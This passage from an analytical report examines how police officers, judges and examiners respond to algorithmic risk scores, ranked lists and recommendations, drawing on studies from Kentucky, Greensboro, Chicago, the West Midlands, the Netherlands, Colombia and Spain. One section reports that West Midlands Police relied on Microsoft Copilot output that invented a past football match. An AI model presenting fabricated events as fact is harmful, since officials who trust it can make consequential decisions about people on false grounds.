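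The researchers used 160 marks of medium or low quality, half with lists of ten candidates and half with lists of twenty. For each mark, most examiners got a list without the true match. The others got a list with the match first, near the top, near the bottom or last. Examiners had to compare the mark with every candidate, even after finding a match, and made 55,200 comparisons in all.

The true match's position in the list made no clear difference overall to how often examiners missed it. They missed it 26 per cent of the time when it came first, 28 per cent near the top, 31 per cent near the bottom and 26 per cent in last place. They spent longer on it when it came first. When they compared prints quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower down than one in first place, but this effect faded when they took more time.

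The examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of the first or second candidate. This could be because the program puts the most similar prints there. Dror and Wertheim reply that some of these errors happened on lists where the true match was further down, including all four errors on such lists of twenty. But those four disappeared when the researchers excluded lists on which an examiner had marked more than one print as a match, probably by a slip of the mouse. A close lookalike can also fool an examiner whether or not the right print is on the list.

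Shuffling a list is a better test, because a print's position then doesn't depend on its similarity. In a second experiment, shuffling raised the odds of missing the true match by nearly half, but in a third it had no such overall effect. Dror and Wertheim conclude that rank affects examiners and that scores affect them much less. The evidence on scores is also mixed, because examiners in the third experiment spent longer on candidates with higher scores.

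A larger database is also more likely to contain a close but false match. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, examiners matched a print from the investigation to the wrong man. Dror and Wertheim note that the two prints were remarkably similar, and that only a search of tens of millions could have turned up such a close lookalike. Examiners should therefore require more similarity when the search was larger. The same caution applies to a list of the top hundred out of 35,000 suspects. Some people will be near the top because of a recording error or an unusual run of reports, and there will be more such people when the program ranks more suspects.

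### Separating the recommendation from the score

Police software often introduces a score and a recommendation together, so it's hard to tell which of them changes decisions. Kentucky's courts already had a risk score when a June 2011 law added a recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses about 131,000 bail decisions from the state to measure the effect of adding the recommendation.

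After an arrest, a court officer added up points for things like pending cases and missed court dates. A total of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then phoned a judge, who had a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. The judge could hear the risk level but not the points. A new law then recommended release without money for everyone at low or moderate risk, while the scoring method stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

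With the recommendation, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent, among low- and moderate-risk cases, but there was no similar rise among high-risk cases. Judges could already hear the risk level, which suggests that the recommendation did more than inform them about risk.

Some of that increase may have come from the risk levels themselves, since the law also required judges to consider them. Albright therefore compared defendants who scored 13, at the top of the moderate level, with those who scored 14, at the bottom of the high level. Before the law, the share released without money bail was 6.5 percentage points higher among those who scored 13, partly because of the words "moderate" and "high". Afterwards the gap was 12.7 percentage points, so the recommendation seems to have added 6.2. Allowing for judges who hadn't used the risk levels before, Albright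 estimates that it added between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. This is an increase of 30 to 40 per cent relative to defendants who scored 14, of whom 16 per cent were released without money bail.

The labels "low" and "moderate" also had an effect by themselves. After the law, defendants with 5 points and those with 6 got the same recommendation, but moving from low to moderate still made a difference of 9.9 percentage points.

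Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the person who follows it. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point to the law. In terms of signal detection theory, a score changes the estimated probability of danger, while a recommendation changes the consequences of each error for the person deciding. Both move the criterion. Albright found the same kind of increase, about 15 percentage points, among people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about those defendants from the recommendation.

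The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because Albright couldn't observe judges' fear of blame. The recommendation also had the authority of a statute, and judges had to make a little effort to depart from it. A suggestion from police software that no law requires might influence officers less.

Kentucky's recommendation protected lenient judges from blame, but fear of blame could push police toward higher grades. If the screen recommends "grade high", a supervisor who grades lower risks being blamed. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Those calls came partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. The chief inspector in Marciniak's study also worried about being blamed for ignoring a high score.

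Whoever writes a recommendation also chooses how often it applies. In Kentucky, about 90 per cent of cases qualified for the lenient recommendation, although judges had previously released only 32 per cent of defendants without requiring money. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff on the same scores at 4 points instead of 14.

### How far the findings apply to police

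Neither these experiments nor the Greensboro trial compared police officers who received single alerts with officers who received a ranked list. The closest evidence comes from the fingerprint examiners and the Kentucky judges, who were doing their real jobs.

Serious violence is also much rarer in police work than faults or mismatched faces were in most of the experiments. Kokje and colleagues varied the share of mismatched faces shown to 78 people between 50, 10 and 5 per cent, without telling them. Overall performance hardly changed, but people answered "match" more readily when mismatches were rare. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, found a similar bias when one pair in ten was a mismatch. The bias was stronger when the program gave yes-or-no answers than when it gave similarity scores. A supervisor who sees hundreds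 of domestic incidents end without serious injury may likewise come to expect the same of the next one.

The students in the chemical plant also got feedback that police rarely get. During practice they heard a sound after every wrong decision, and then the researchers told them how often each colour was right. A supervisor who grades an incident as medium may never find out what happened to the victim, and so can't learn how often "medium" is wrong. Unless the force works this out for each grade and tells its officers, they can't match their response to the grades as the students did to the colours.

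Ranking probably matters more in police work than in the fingerprint experiments. Examiners in those experiments had to look at every candidate, whereas patrol officers in Cambridgeshire never see the names below the cut-off.

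## Whether ranked lists change daily police work

A ranked list affects police work only if officers look at it and have time to act on it. The Greensboro warrant trial is the best test of whether they do, because it randomized which wanted people officers could see.

### The Greensboro trial

To serve a warrant, officers have to find the person named on it, usually to arrest them. The Greensboro Police Department disbanded its warrant squad in about 2017 for lack of money and staff. Detectives and a tactical team kept the most urgent cases, and commanders hoped patrol officers would serve the other warrants in their spare time.

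From 1 March to 31 July 2019, the 180 officers assigned to two of the city's four districts could open a website that showed wanted people on a map, with each person's risk score and the date of each warrant. The website showed 620 people, chosen at random, and hid the other 641. The two groups had almost equal average risk scores, at 39.8 and 39.0.

If the list had guided officers' work, they would have served more warrants on the people they could see, served them sooner, or chosen people with higher scores. Taniguchi and colleagues found no significant difference on any of these points among warrants issued during the trial:

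| | People officers could see | Hidden people |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants issued | 611 | 666 |
| Warrants served | 262 (43%) | 299 (45%) |
| Median time to service | 18 days | 17 days |
| People served | 202 | 215 |
| Their average risk score | 43.7 | 41.6 |

The article's text gives a total of 488 people served, but its tables add up to 417. The larger number comes from a draft report, *Applying Data Science to Justice Systems* (2019), in which the same team counted 235 visible and 253 hidden people. The team seems to have recounted and left the old total in the text. In the draft, officers served 50 per cent of visible warrants and 53 per cent of hidden ones, which led to the same conclusion.

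The trial was large enough to rule out a medium effect but not a small one. Taniguchi and colleagues calculate that they could have detected a change of 11 or 12 per cent in warrant service. The standard error of the difference was 2.8 percentage points, so appearing on the list probably changed the share of warrants served by between -7.5 and +3.5 points. The range should be slightly wider, because one arrest can clear several warrants. Even a gain of 3.5 points would have meant only about 21 more warrants served in five months.

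The result for risk scores is less certain. If the list raised the average score of the people served by two points, as the table suggests, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting the increase.

Officers served warrants faster during the trial than in the 14 months before it, and were about a third more likely to serve an outstanding warrant at any given time. But they served warrants on hidden people as quickly as on visible ones, so there's no reason to credit the list. Commanders had been sending emails urging officers to serve warrants, and after about two months a captain began sending supervisors figures for each squad. That may have sped up the work, but so may anything else that changed in Greensboro that year.

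Taniguchi and colleagues suggest that officers concentrated on newer warrants because the website displayed the dates. This doesn't explain why officers were just as quick with warrants that the website hid.

The same officers dealt with both groups, so the comparison would miss any effect the website had on their interest in warrants generally. But the number of warrants they served each week didn't clearly rise. They also didn't seem to be giving up other work to look for wanted people. Traffic stops showed no clear change, although other work that officers start on their own initiative fell by about a fifth.

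### Why patrol officers ignored the list

Officers hardly used the website. Over five months, officers in the two districts logged 44 attempts to serve a warrant, 12 of them successful, according to the draft report. Logging was optional, so some officers may have looked up a name and never recorded the visit. Even so, the 12 logged successes are far fewer than the 262 warrants they served on visible people.

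Researchers interviewed nine members of the department, including officers who had used the website and officers who hadn't. The interviewees said repeatedly that serving warrants wasn't a priority. Some saw the end of the warrant squad as a sign of this, and commanders preferred officers to spend any free time during their shifts on hot-spot policing. Officers also said they had little free time.

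Attempts to serve a warrant usually fail. One officer put the failure rate at 95 per cent, while entries on the website suggest about 81 per cent. Of the 81 notes officers left there, 39 were about a bad address and 36 were about getting no answer or not finding the person. The department generally wants two officers on each attempt. If an attempt takes them half an hour, including travel, a failure rate of 81 per cent means more than five hours of police time for each warrant served.

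A risk score predicts how dangerous people are, not whether they will be at home, so it doesn't help officers find them. Officers liked the map and asked for photographs, dates of birth and a way to correct addresses. A list that accounted for how easily police could find each person might have been more useful to them.

Officers seem to have served most warrants by chance, after stopping a driver or pedestrian for some other reason and discovering that the person was wanted. A person's place on a list makes no difference to such an arrest. Taniguchi and colleagues connect this with a theory that technology works best when it supports tasks people already do. Greensboro's website supported a task that patrol officers seldom did on purpose.

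The team concludes that the trial probably failed because it was poorly implemented. On this view, ranking might still work in a department that gave officers time for warrants and judged them by how many they served. A longer trial might also have gone better, since officers may have assumed that commanders would soon lose interest.

But Greensboro had made more than a token effort. The website was easy to use, a captain trained each squad in person for about half an hour, and commanders kept sending reminders. Many forces that buy a ranking program will probably do no more than this, so they have little reason to expect better results from patrol officers.

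### Chicago's list without instructions

Chicago police did act on a list, but not as its designers had intended. In March 2013 the department sent its 22 district commanders the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people with a high estimated risk of being murdered. The estimates came from a program that counted how often police had arrested each person with someone who was later murdered, or with an associate of such a victim. The aim was to reduce gun violence involving the people on the list, whether they were likely to be victims or offenders.

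*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) reports that commanders got no specific instructions on what to do with people on the list. Seven districts sent officers to find them, usually at home. Ten told officers to make contact if they happened to notice someone on the list, and five did both. Only one district formally offered help. There, the commander or a deputy visited people together with someone from a charity that arranges services for former offenders.

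Saunders and colleagues compared the people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Over the next year, those on the list were 39 per cent more likely to have some recorded contact with police. Some of this difference may reflect better record-keeping, because commanders had asked for contact and officers had a reason to write it down. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or murdered.

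Police arrested nine people on the list for shootings, compared with five in the matched group. After adjusting for remaining differences, Saunders and colleagues estimate that being on the list nearly tripled a person's chance of such an arrest. This estimate is very uncertain because there were so few arrests, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 6.7 times. It was the only clear difference among the five outcomes related to gun violence that they tested.

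The department attributed the increase in arrests to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting. This is plausible, because additional contact with police accounted for very little of the increase. If so, the list changed how police investigated shootings rather than how they tried to prevent them. Officers may have solved more shootings this way, but they may also have unfairly suspected people who had once been arrested with someone who was later murdered. The study counted arrests, not convictions, so it can't show which happened more often.

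The list was short enough to be practical, averaging 19 people per district, but senior officers paid it little attention. Commanders were supposed to answer for it at COMPSTAT, the regular meetings where they present their districts' results. The researchers watched 48 presentations. Nobody mentioned the list in 33 of them, and it came up without discussion in six. In the other nine, senior officers gave some advice, such as looking for ways to detain people for longer instead of arresting them for minor offences. The researchers saw no sign that anyone later checked whether commanders had followed the advice.

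Fortune (2016) reported that Hollywood blamed the programme's failure more on poor implementation than on the idea of predictive policing. But the prediction was also a serious problem, because only three of the 405 people murdered in Chicago in the year after the list came out were on it. Even perfect protection for everyone on the list would have saved only those three and anyone murdered by people on the list.

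Later versions covered far more people, and supervision remained poor. By July 2018 nearly 400,000 people had scores, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The program scored everyone police had arrested in the four years before the calculation, including people with no history of violence. It did not score gunshot victims who had no arrest record.

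All sworn officers could look up the scores, and nobody monitored their use. The department used the scores to help choose people for social support, and commanders may have used them to choose people for tougher prosecution. Two commanders told the inspector general's staff that they knew of no formal training. One commander estimated that about 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police had confirmed only 16 per cent as gang members.

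The department also didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who stayed out of trouble throughout kept his old score, and someone first arrested in 2017 had no score. Officers might have acted on information more than two years old without knowing it, and any who did know would have had good reason to ignore the list. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

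### Nine hundred names

In the English West Midlands, the list was too long to be practical. From October 2021 to May 2022, officers in two offender management units tried a dashboard that graded people from "low" to "super high" by the harm of their current offending. A separate model forecast whose offending would become more harmful. Babuta interviewed 15 officers and staff and received 11 survey replies for *Independent Report on the West Midlands Police RFSDi Harm Score* (2022).

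One constable found 900 people with high scores in a single area and did not intend to go through them all. Another said that one person's record could take three to five minutes to load. At that speed, opening 900 records would take 45 to 75 hours. The dashboard also lacked detailed filters, so it might describe an offence as "acquisitive" without distinguishing burglary from robbery. Constables asked for a list of the top 20 or 30 people for each type of crime.

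Officers also thought that the dashboard listed the wrong people. Some people with high scores were already in prison. Some people the officers considered dangerous were missing, because the program scored only people police had charged and used only the force's own records. A prolific burglar who moved in from another area, for example, would not appear. Babuta points out that nobody had checked these supposed errors, and that the officers may have been wrong about who was dangerous. But officers who think a list is wrong will probably stop opening it, even if its scores are accurate.

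Both inspectors who answered the survey found the harm score useful, but none of the nine constables and sergeants did. Babuta attributes this partly to the inspectors having helped develop the dashboard and understanding it better. One sergeant described leaving an hour's online training "as confused as when I started", and most interviewees didn't clearly distinguish the harm score from the forecast.

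The inspectors also had a different job, which was to decide whom the units should manage. They said the scores had drawn their attention to a group of offenders under 25, most of whom had no management plan. A score is less useful to constables and sergeants with an existing caseload because it doesn't show what to do next. They had to open other databases to find out why someone had scored highly, and the dashboard didn't show a photograph.

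The English force that Marciniak studied avoided some of these problems. Its officers could filter the ranking and open case files on the same platform, and senior officers referred to the scores at the meetings where they assigned work. The scores therefore became part of an existing routine in which someone could ask questions.

A chief inspector described a case in which a high score had helped. A neighbour had reported a threat, and the officers who attended treated it as a dispute between two brothers. The score led a colleague to look at the case again. The chief inspector then read the history of the boy who had made the threat, concluded that he might stab his brother, and put much stricter safeguards in place. Interviewees suggested that such cases were rare.

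Even these officers couldn't keep up with the list. The chief inspector said that working with one person took three to six months, while every meeting brought a couple of new names. A team that could work with ten people at a time, for example, would have room for about one new person every two weeks if each took four and a half months on average. If two new names reached the top of the list every two weeks, the team would keep falling further behind. The force had no policy for choosing between old and new names, so the chief inspector relied on instinct and tried to manage "maybe the top one or two".

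These accounts come from seven keen users, and Marciniak had no figures on arrests or reoffending to compare them with. They show that officers can fit scores into their daily work, but not whether doing so prevents crime.

West Midlands Police have been trying to improve their dashboard since the evaluation. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 09.11.22* (2023) lists plans to add filters for types of crime, include suspects and make the scores available to all offender management units. The forecasting model was out of use in August 2023 (West Midlands Police, 2023) because the ethics committee wanted more information.

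By July 2024 the force had designed a new dashboard for the harm score and was arguing to the committee that the score should include suspects (West Midlands Police, 2024). Including them would address the complaint about missing names, but it would also give more people high scores unless the force raised its thresholds. The force also wants offender managers to use the score when they decide whom to stop managing. Babuta had advised against scoring people already under management, because a wrongly low score could lead officers to stop managing somebody dangerous.

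## How officers weigh a recommendation against their own view

Officers often already have an opinion about a case when they read a recommendation, and if the two disagree, they have to decide which to believe. Researchers have studied this choice in experiments with Dutch police officers, Dutch civil servants and Colombian police captains. The researchers who ran the Dutch police experiment concluded that automation bias seems less of a danger in police work than in fields like aviation and health care, because officers weigh advice against their own professional knowledge.

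### Two places to wait for a suspect

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) asked 124 Dutch police officers where they would go to help catch fleeing suspects. The officers read up to three short scenarios online, about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. Each scenario offered two places where a patrol could wait, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers based the mock system on one that the Dutch police were developing.

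The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place would match their professional judgement. In the cash machine robbery, for example, the offenders left in a fast car, and officers said that such robbers almost always escape by motorway. Advice to wait near the motorway matched this judgement, while advice to wait at the other place contradicted it. The researchers randomly varied which advice an officer saw and whether it came with a one-sentence explanation. Officers then chose a place and rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7. Together they completed 294 scenarios.

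| Average trust in the advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that fitted officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice that contradicted it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice more when it fit their own view, by just under 0.4 points on average. Explanations made no significant difference, although the experiment was too small to rule out an improvement of up to 0.4 points. The explanations were also very simple. One was that robbers often flee by motorway, which the officers already knew.

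*New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers' judgment* (2023), the ALGOPOL research project's own summary, states that officers trust the system only when it confirms what they already thought. "Only" is too strong, because officers rated their trust in contradicting advice at about 4.9 on average, well above the middle of the scale. They also didn't find this advice very contradictory. They rated its match with their professional judgement only about one point lower on a seven-point scale than that of the fitting advice.

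Officers who trust advice more when it matches their own view aren't necessarily biased. Suppose an officer choosing between two places is right 70 per cent of the time, the system is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, they will be right 90 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the system will be right 63 per cent of the time. The officer should therefore trust the system more when it agrees, but still follow it when it disagrees. If the officer were more accurate than the system, the officer should override it when they disagree.

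Selten and colleagues call the pattern they found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. But neither place on the map was the correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether officers trusted the advice too much or too little.

### Did the advice change anyone's mind?

Selten and colleagues also conclude that officers follow advice that fits their judgement, but they tested this only indirectly. They found that officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. They didn't report how often officers followed advice that fit their judgement and how often they followed advice that contradicted it. By their estimates, officers whose trust was 0.4 points higher were only about two percentage points more likely to follow the recommendation.

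The published statistics imply that officers followed about 170 of the 294 recommendations, or 58 per cent. The advice matched officers' judgement in 132 scenarios and contradicted it in 162. So officers must have followed at least 38 recommendations that contradicted their judgement, even if they followed all 132 that matched it.

Officers who ignored the advice would have agreed with it 45 per cent of the time if they always chose the expected place, and half the time if they chose at random. Officers actually agreed with it 58 per cent of the time, so the advice probably changed some decisions.

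The researchers couldn't tell which advice changed officers' decisions because they didn't compare those decisions with what officers choose without a recommendation. They had shown the same scenarios to a group that received no recommendation, but they left this group out of the analysis because its responses couldn't be used to test any of the hypotheses they had registered in advance.

Measuring the effect of the advice requires knowing how often officers without advice choose the expected place. Suppose officers chose that place 78 per cent of the time when the system recommended it, and 59 per cent of the time when it recommended the other place. These invented figures would fit the total of 170. If officers without advice chose the expected place 78 per cent of the time, then recommending it had no effect, and recommending the other place changed about one decision in five. If they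 chose it 59 per cent of the time, then recommending the other place had no effect, and recommending the expected place changed about one decision in five. The first result would contradict the researchers' conclusion and the second would support it, but the published figures are not enough to tell which is right.

### A low score and a good report

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from people. In their first study, 605 Dutch citizens imagined that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe.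 The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and told the others that consultants had.

Few participants followed the scores. Of those who thought the scores came from an algorithm, 11.5 per cent let the lowest-scoring teacher go, compared with 11.9 per cent of those who thought they came from consultants. About four in five participants in each group instead let go the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in this study, or in two later ones with 904 citizens and 1,345 civil servants.

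They used "automation bias" to mean trusting an algorithm more than a human adviser, so their comparison would not detect over-reliance that was equally strong with both. In the face recognition experiment by Howard and colleagues, worthless labels influenced people just as much when they supposedly came from a human as when they came from a computer.

The school board task also made conflicting evidence easy to notice, because the score and the evaluation were side by side in one table. A police supervisor may have to open another database to find out that a score is wrong. Part of automation bias is failing to look for such evidence, which participants in this experiment didn't have to do.

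The participants may have relied on the score too little. Nearly nine in ten overrode it, although the researchers had told them it was 95 per cent accurate at predicting teachers' performance. They seem to have given more weight to a vivid sentence about a teacher's work than to the score.

The second study also tested selective adherence. For some participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc changed the lowest-scoring teacher's surname from a typical Dutch one to El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. These participants were more likely to follow the low score and let her go. The surname's effect did not differ significantly between scores from an algorithm and scores from people.

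The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used people's nationality to help decide whom to investigate. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no results from civil servants before the scandal. Civil servants may always have differed from the public in this respect, or those in the study may have guessed why one teacher had a Moroccan surname. If the scandal was the reason, its effect may fade as people forget it.

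Some of the clearest evidence of selective adherence in real decisions comes from courts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a study of Kentucky's bail reform by Stevenson, who found that judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for Black ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that defendants' age, marital status, employment and race all helped to predict when judges would depart from an algorithm's advice in sentencing. A judge may have good reason to consider a steady job that the score leaves out. A difference by race is harder to justify, although race may be linked to facts in the file that the researchers couldn't see.

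### More reports, less crime

An officer's own view can also be wrong because of the data behind it. Police records contain only the crimes that somebody reported or that officers discovered. Differences in recorded crime between places therefore reflect both how much crime there is and how much of it reaches the police. In Colombia, people report about 31 per cent of crimes, but the share is 43 per cent in Bogotá and 22 per cent in rural areas. Recorded crimes are not a representative sample of all crimes, a problem statisticians call **selection**.

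Software that learns from police records can repeat their distortions. In a simulation based on Bogotá, *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021) found that unequal reporting could move predicted hot spots away from places with high crime. Arrest records have a similar problem. *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* estimates that Black people in Chicago and Seattle made up 56 per cent of those arrested but about 49 per cent of those whom police could have arrested.

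The correction is simple if the reporting rate is known:

actual crimes = reported crimes ÷ reporting rate

González, De Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, give an example with two neighbourhoods:

| | Reported crimes | Reporting rate | Actual crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood A | 120 | 75% | 160 |
| Neighbourhood B | 100 | 50% | 200 |

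Neighbourhood A has more reports than B but less crime, so an officer who goes by the number of reports would send the patrol to the wrong place.

The same team tested whether police make this mistake and reported the results in a newer draft, *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2026). The participants were 182 captains in Colombia's national police, who had served an average of 14 years and were training for promotion. A quarter had just been commanding police stations, a job that includes deciding where to send patrols.

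The captains saw pairs of invented neighbourhoods and had a minute to say which had more crime. They saw the number of reports and the reporting rate for each, and had an on-screen calculator. The researchers had explained how reporting worked, checked that the captains understood it and corrected any mistakes. They paid five dollars for a correct answer in one randomly chosen round of each part of the experiment. They also removed luck, so dividing reports by the reporting rate always gave the right answer.

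In some pairs, the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, so captains could choose correctly without adjusting for the reporting rate. They were right in 77 per cent of these pairs. When they needed to adjust, they were right in only 41 per cent, which is worse than chance. If their other mistakes were equally common in both kinds of pair, captains adjusted for the reporting rate only about a third of the time.

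They did no better in the hard cases when the difference in crime was large, or when the researchers removed other information from the screen to make the reporting rates stand out more. Even captains who had answered every comprehension question correctly made the mistake.

Many captains didn't think the reporting rate mattered. In one round they saw the number of reports and could choose to see one more fact about the neighbourhoods. Thirty-six per cent chose something other than the reporting rate, such as unemployment or average age, although none of the alternatives gave any information about crime. Captains who had recently planned patrols were 20 percentage points more likely to choose the reporting rate than those from administrative jobs.

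Captains' beliefs about real crime reports made a bigger difference. Those most aware that reports distort the picture of crime did about as well in hard cases as in easy ones, while accuracy fell by 49 percentage points in hard cases among those who trusted reports most. Professional knowledge helped in this task, but only if it included how the records are produced.

### An algorithm that made the correction

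For the last six rounds, González and colleagues gave some captains a recommendation from an algorithm that adjusted for reporting rates. Others got a recommendation from an algorithm that used only the number of reports, and a third group got no advice. They told captains who got a recommendation which kind of algorithm it came from. Both algorithms sometimes made additional mistakes, but the one that adjusted for reporting rates was usually right.

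The correcting algorithm did not significantly improve captains' accuracy in hard cases. The researchers split captains into halves by how well they had done in earlier hard cases. The weaker half overrode the correcting algorithm in 68 or 69 per cent of hard cases and the other algorithm in only 18 or 20 per cent (the draft's passages give different figures). The stronger half overrode the other algorithm more often than the correcting one.

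González and colleagues conclude that captains trusted an algorithm when it supported their way of reading the data and rejected it when it didn't. This would be selective adherence without any prejudice about people, since the neighbourhoods were invented.

But captains who ignored the advice would have produced much the same figures. In the hard cases, a captain who always picks the neighbourhood with more reports will disagree with a correcting algorithm and agree with an uncorrected one without looking at either. Captains in the weaker half had been wrong in more than two-thirds of the hard cases before they saw any advice. If they had kept choosing the same way, they would have overridden the correcting algorithm about as often as they did. Each of these figures also comes from only about 30 captains.

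The advice didn't help the people who needed it most, whether captains rejected it or ignored it. A force that buys better software can't assume that its officers' decisions will improve, even if it tells them what the software corrects for.

When an officer and a program both rely on the number of reports, they will often agree, and the officer may take the agreement as confirmation. In the example of A and B, both would wrongly choose A. The earlier calculation, in which agreement raised accuracy to 90 per cent, assumed that the officer's mistakes were independent of the program's, which won't be true if both learned from the same records.

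Scores for people can have the same problem. Hale's neighbour heard shouting and called the police, but a man who threatens his partner in an isolated farmhouse may do so for years without getting a record. The program may then give him a low risk score, and the officers who know the area may also consider him harmless.

Acting on a mistake of this kind can also produce data that reinforce it. When González and colleagues gave one invented city a higher average reporting rate than another, captains became 20 percentage points more likely to predict more crime there, although crime was equally common in both. For some captains, the researchers also raised a city's reporting rate by 15 percentage points each time the captain predicted more crime there. This imitated how police can record more of an area's crime when they patrol it more. Among captains who faced both conditions, 37 per cent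 chose the same city six times in a row, whereas about 3 per cent would have done so if they had always answered correctly.

### Does instinct protect officers?

*Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Karanasios, 2026) describes "gut policing" as fast pattern recognition that officers develop through training and years of dealing with incidents. If officers trust this instinct more than software, they might be safe from automation bias. The experiments give this idea some support, since Dutch officers trusted advice a little less when it contradicted their own view, and many Colombian captains disregarded an algorithm altogether.

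A case that Karanasios recounts shows that police, too, can rely on false information from AI. In November 2025, Israeli fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv were due to travel to Birmingham for a match against Aston Villa. West Midlands Police used false information from the AI assistant Microsoft Copilot in deciding to keep them away. The information included an earlier match against West Ham United that had never taken place. Senior officers repeated false information from Copilot at safety meetings and to members of Parliament.

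Anyone could have looked up whether the match took place, so this seems to be a clear failure to check. It may also have been selective adherence, since officers would have been less likely to question the false report if they already believed the fans were dangerous. Karen Bradley, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the case, said that information showing the fans to be a high risk "was trusted without proper scrutiny". One case can't show how common such mistakes are, and a chatbot's account of past events is different from a risk score, but the case shows that experienced officers can accept false output when making an important decision.

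Instinct can protect officers from simply deferring to a recommendation only if they have formed their own view. The Dutch officers could easily imagine where a robber would go. A supervisor who grades dozens of incidents from brief notes may have no strong feeling about most of them, and may see the risk level before reading anything else. In Spain, officers fill in a form, VioGén proposes a risk level, and the officers seldom change it.

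Neither Dutch experiment tested whether people overlook cases that a system has not flagged. In the earlier example of 1,000 domestic incidents, the software left 900 unflagged, and 880 of those did not lead to serious violence. A supervisor who treated every unflagged incident as safe would be right 98 per cent of the time, and would have little reason to doubt this approach until one of the other 20 led to serious violence.

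A decision aid's good record may make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of automation bias among American military cadets, cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The Dutch officers had never used the mock system and saw it at most three times. Selten and colleagues acknowledge that automation bias occurs mainly where people have long used highly reliable systems, and they recommend studying what happens when officers use such a system repeatedly.

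An officer's freedom to act on instinct also depends on the force. Selten and colleagues cite a comparison of similar crime prediction systems in the Netherlands and Germany. Dutch police treated theirs as a "helping hand", while German officers found it harder to depart from the system's recommendations.

Other studies ask officers about their attitudes, which are an uncertain guide to behaviour. *Current Status and Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Application in Police Law Enforcement* describes an experiment on what makes 200 Chinese officers more or less willing to use AI. *Contextual determinants of police attitudes toward AI-assisted policing* (2026) reports another experiment, based on short written scenarios.

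*AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* (Akue, 2026), a study design registered with the College of Policing, would measure decisions more directly. In this master's project at Brunel University, people with police or intelligence experience judge an ambiguous terrorism case with or without an AI risk score. The design includes a group without advice, which the Dutch analysis left out. But with about 24 people in each of its five groups, the study is likely to detect only large effects.

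Relying on instinct can also be dangerous when the software is right. In Marciniak's study, it seems to have been right about the two brothers, whose dispute the attending officers had underestimated.

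## Why Spanish police seldom change the automatic risk level

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in July 2007 to help police protect women from violent partners and former partners. Officers answer questions about a case, and the program grades the risk of another attack. By January 2025 they had made more than 7.1 million assessments, covering over 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets out the rules police now follow. Officers reportedly keep the automatic risk level about 95 per cent of the time. Officers who check every case carefully could keep it that often too, so the figure does not prove that they defer to the program, as critics claim.

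### From the interview to the patrols

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. An officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions on topics including weapons, money problems and controlling behaviour, and VioGén graded her risk as low. The police accepted the grade, and she went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and stabbed her to death seven weeks later (The New York Times, *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her*, 2024).

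The officer, never the victim, fills in the form, and should first check the victim's account against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives and documents. VioGén then adds up the weighted answers, as the Basque form does. The version introduced in 2016 had 39 questions and a maximum score of about 77. *Auditoría Externa de VioGén*, an outside audit by Eticas from 2022, lists the cut-offs between VioGén's five risk levels and the share of active cases at each. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), a book published by the ministry, gives the protection measures shown in the table.

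| Risk level | Score on the 2016 form | Examples of police measures | Active cases in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Up to 9.4 | Advice on rights and self-protection | 45.3% |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | Occasional phone calls, a 24-hour contact number | 41.8% |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | Occasional patrols at her home and workplace | 12.0% |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | Frequent patrols, some checks on the man's movements | 0.8% |
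| Extreme | Above 45.3 | Constant protection until the threat passes | 0.02% |

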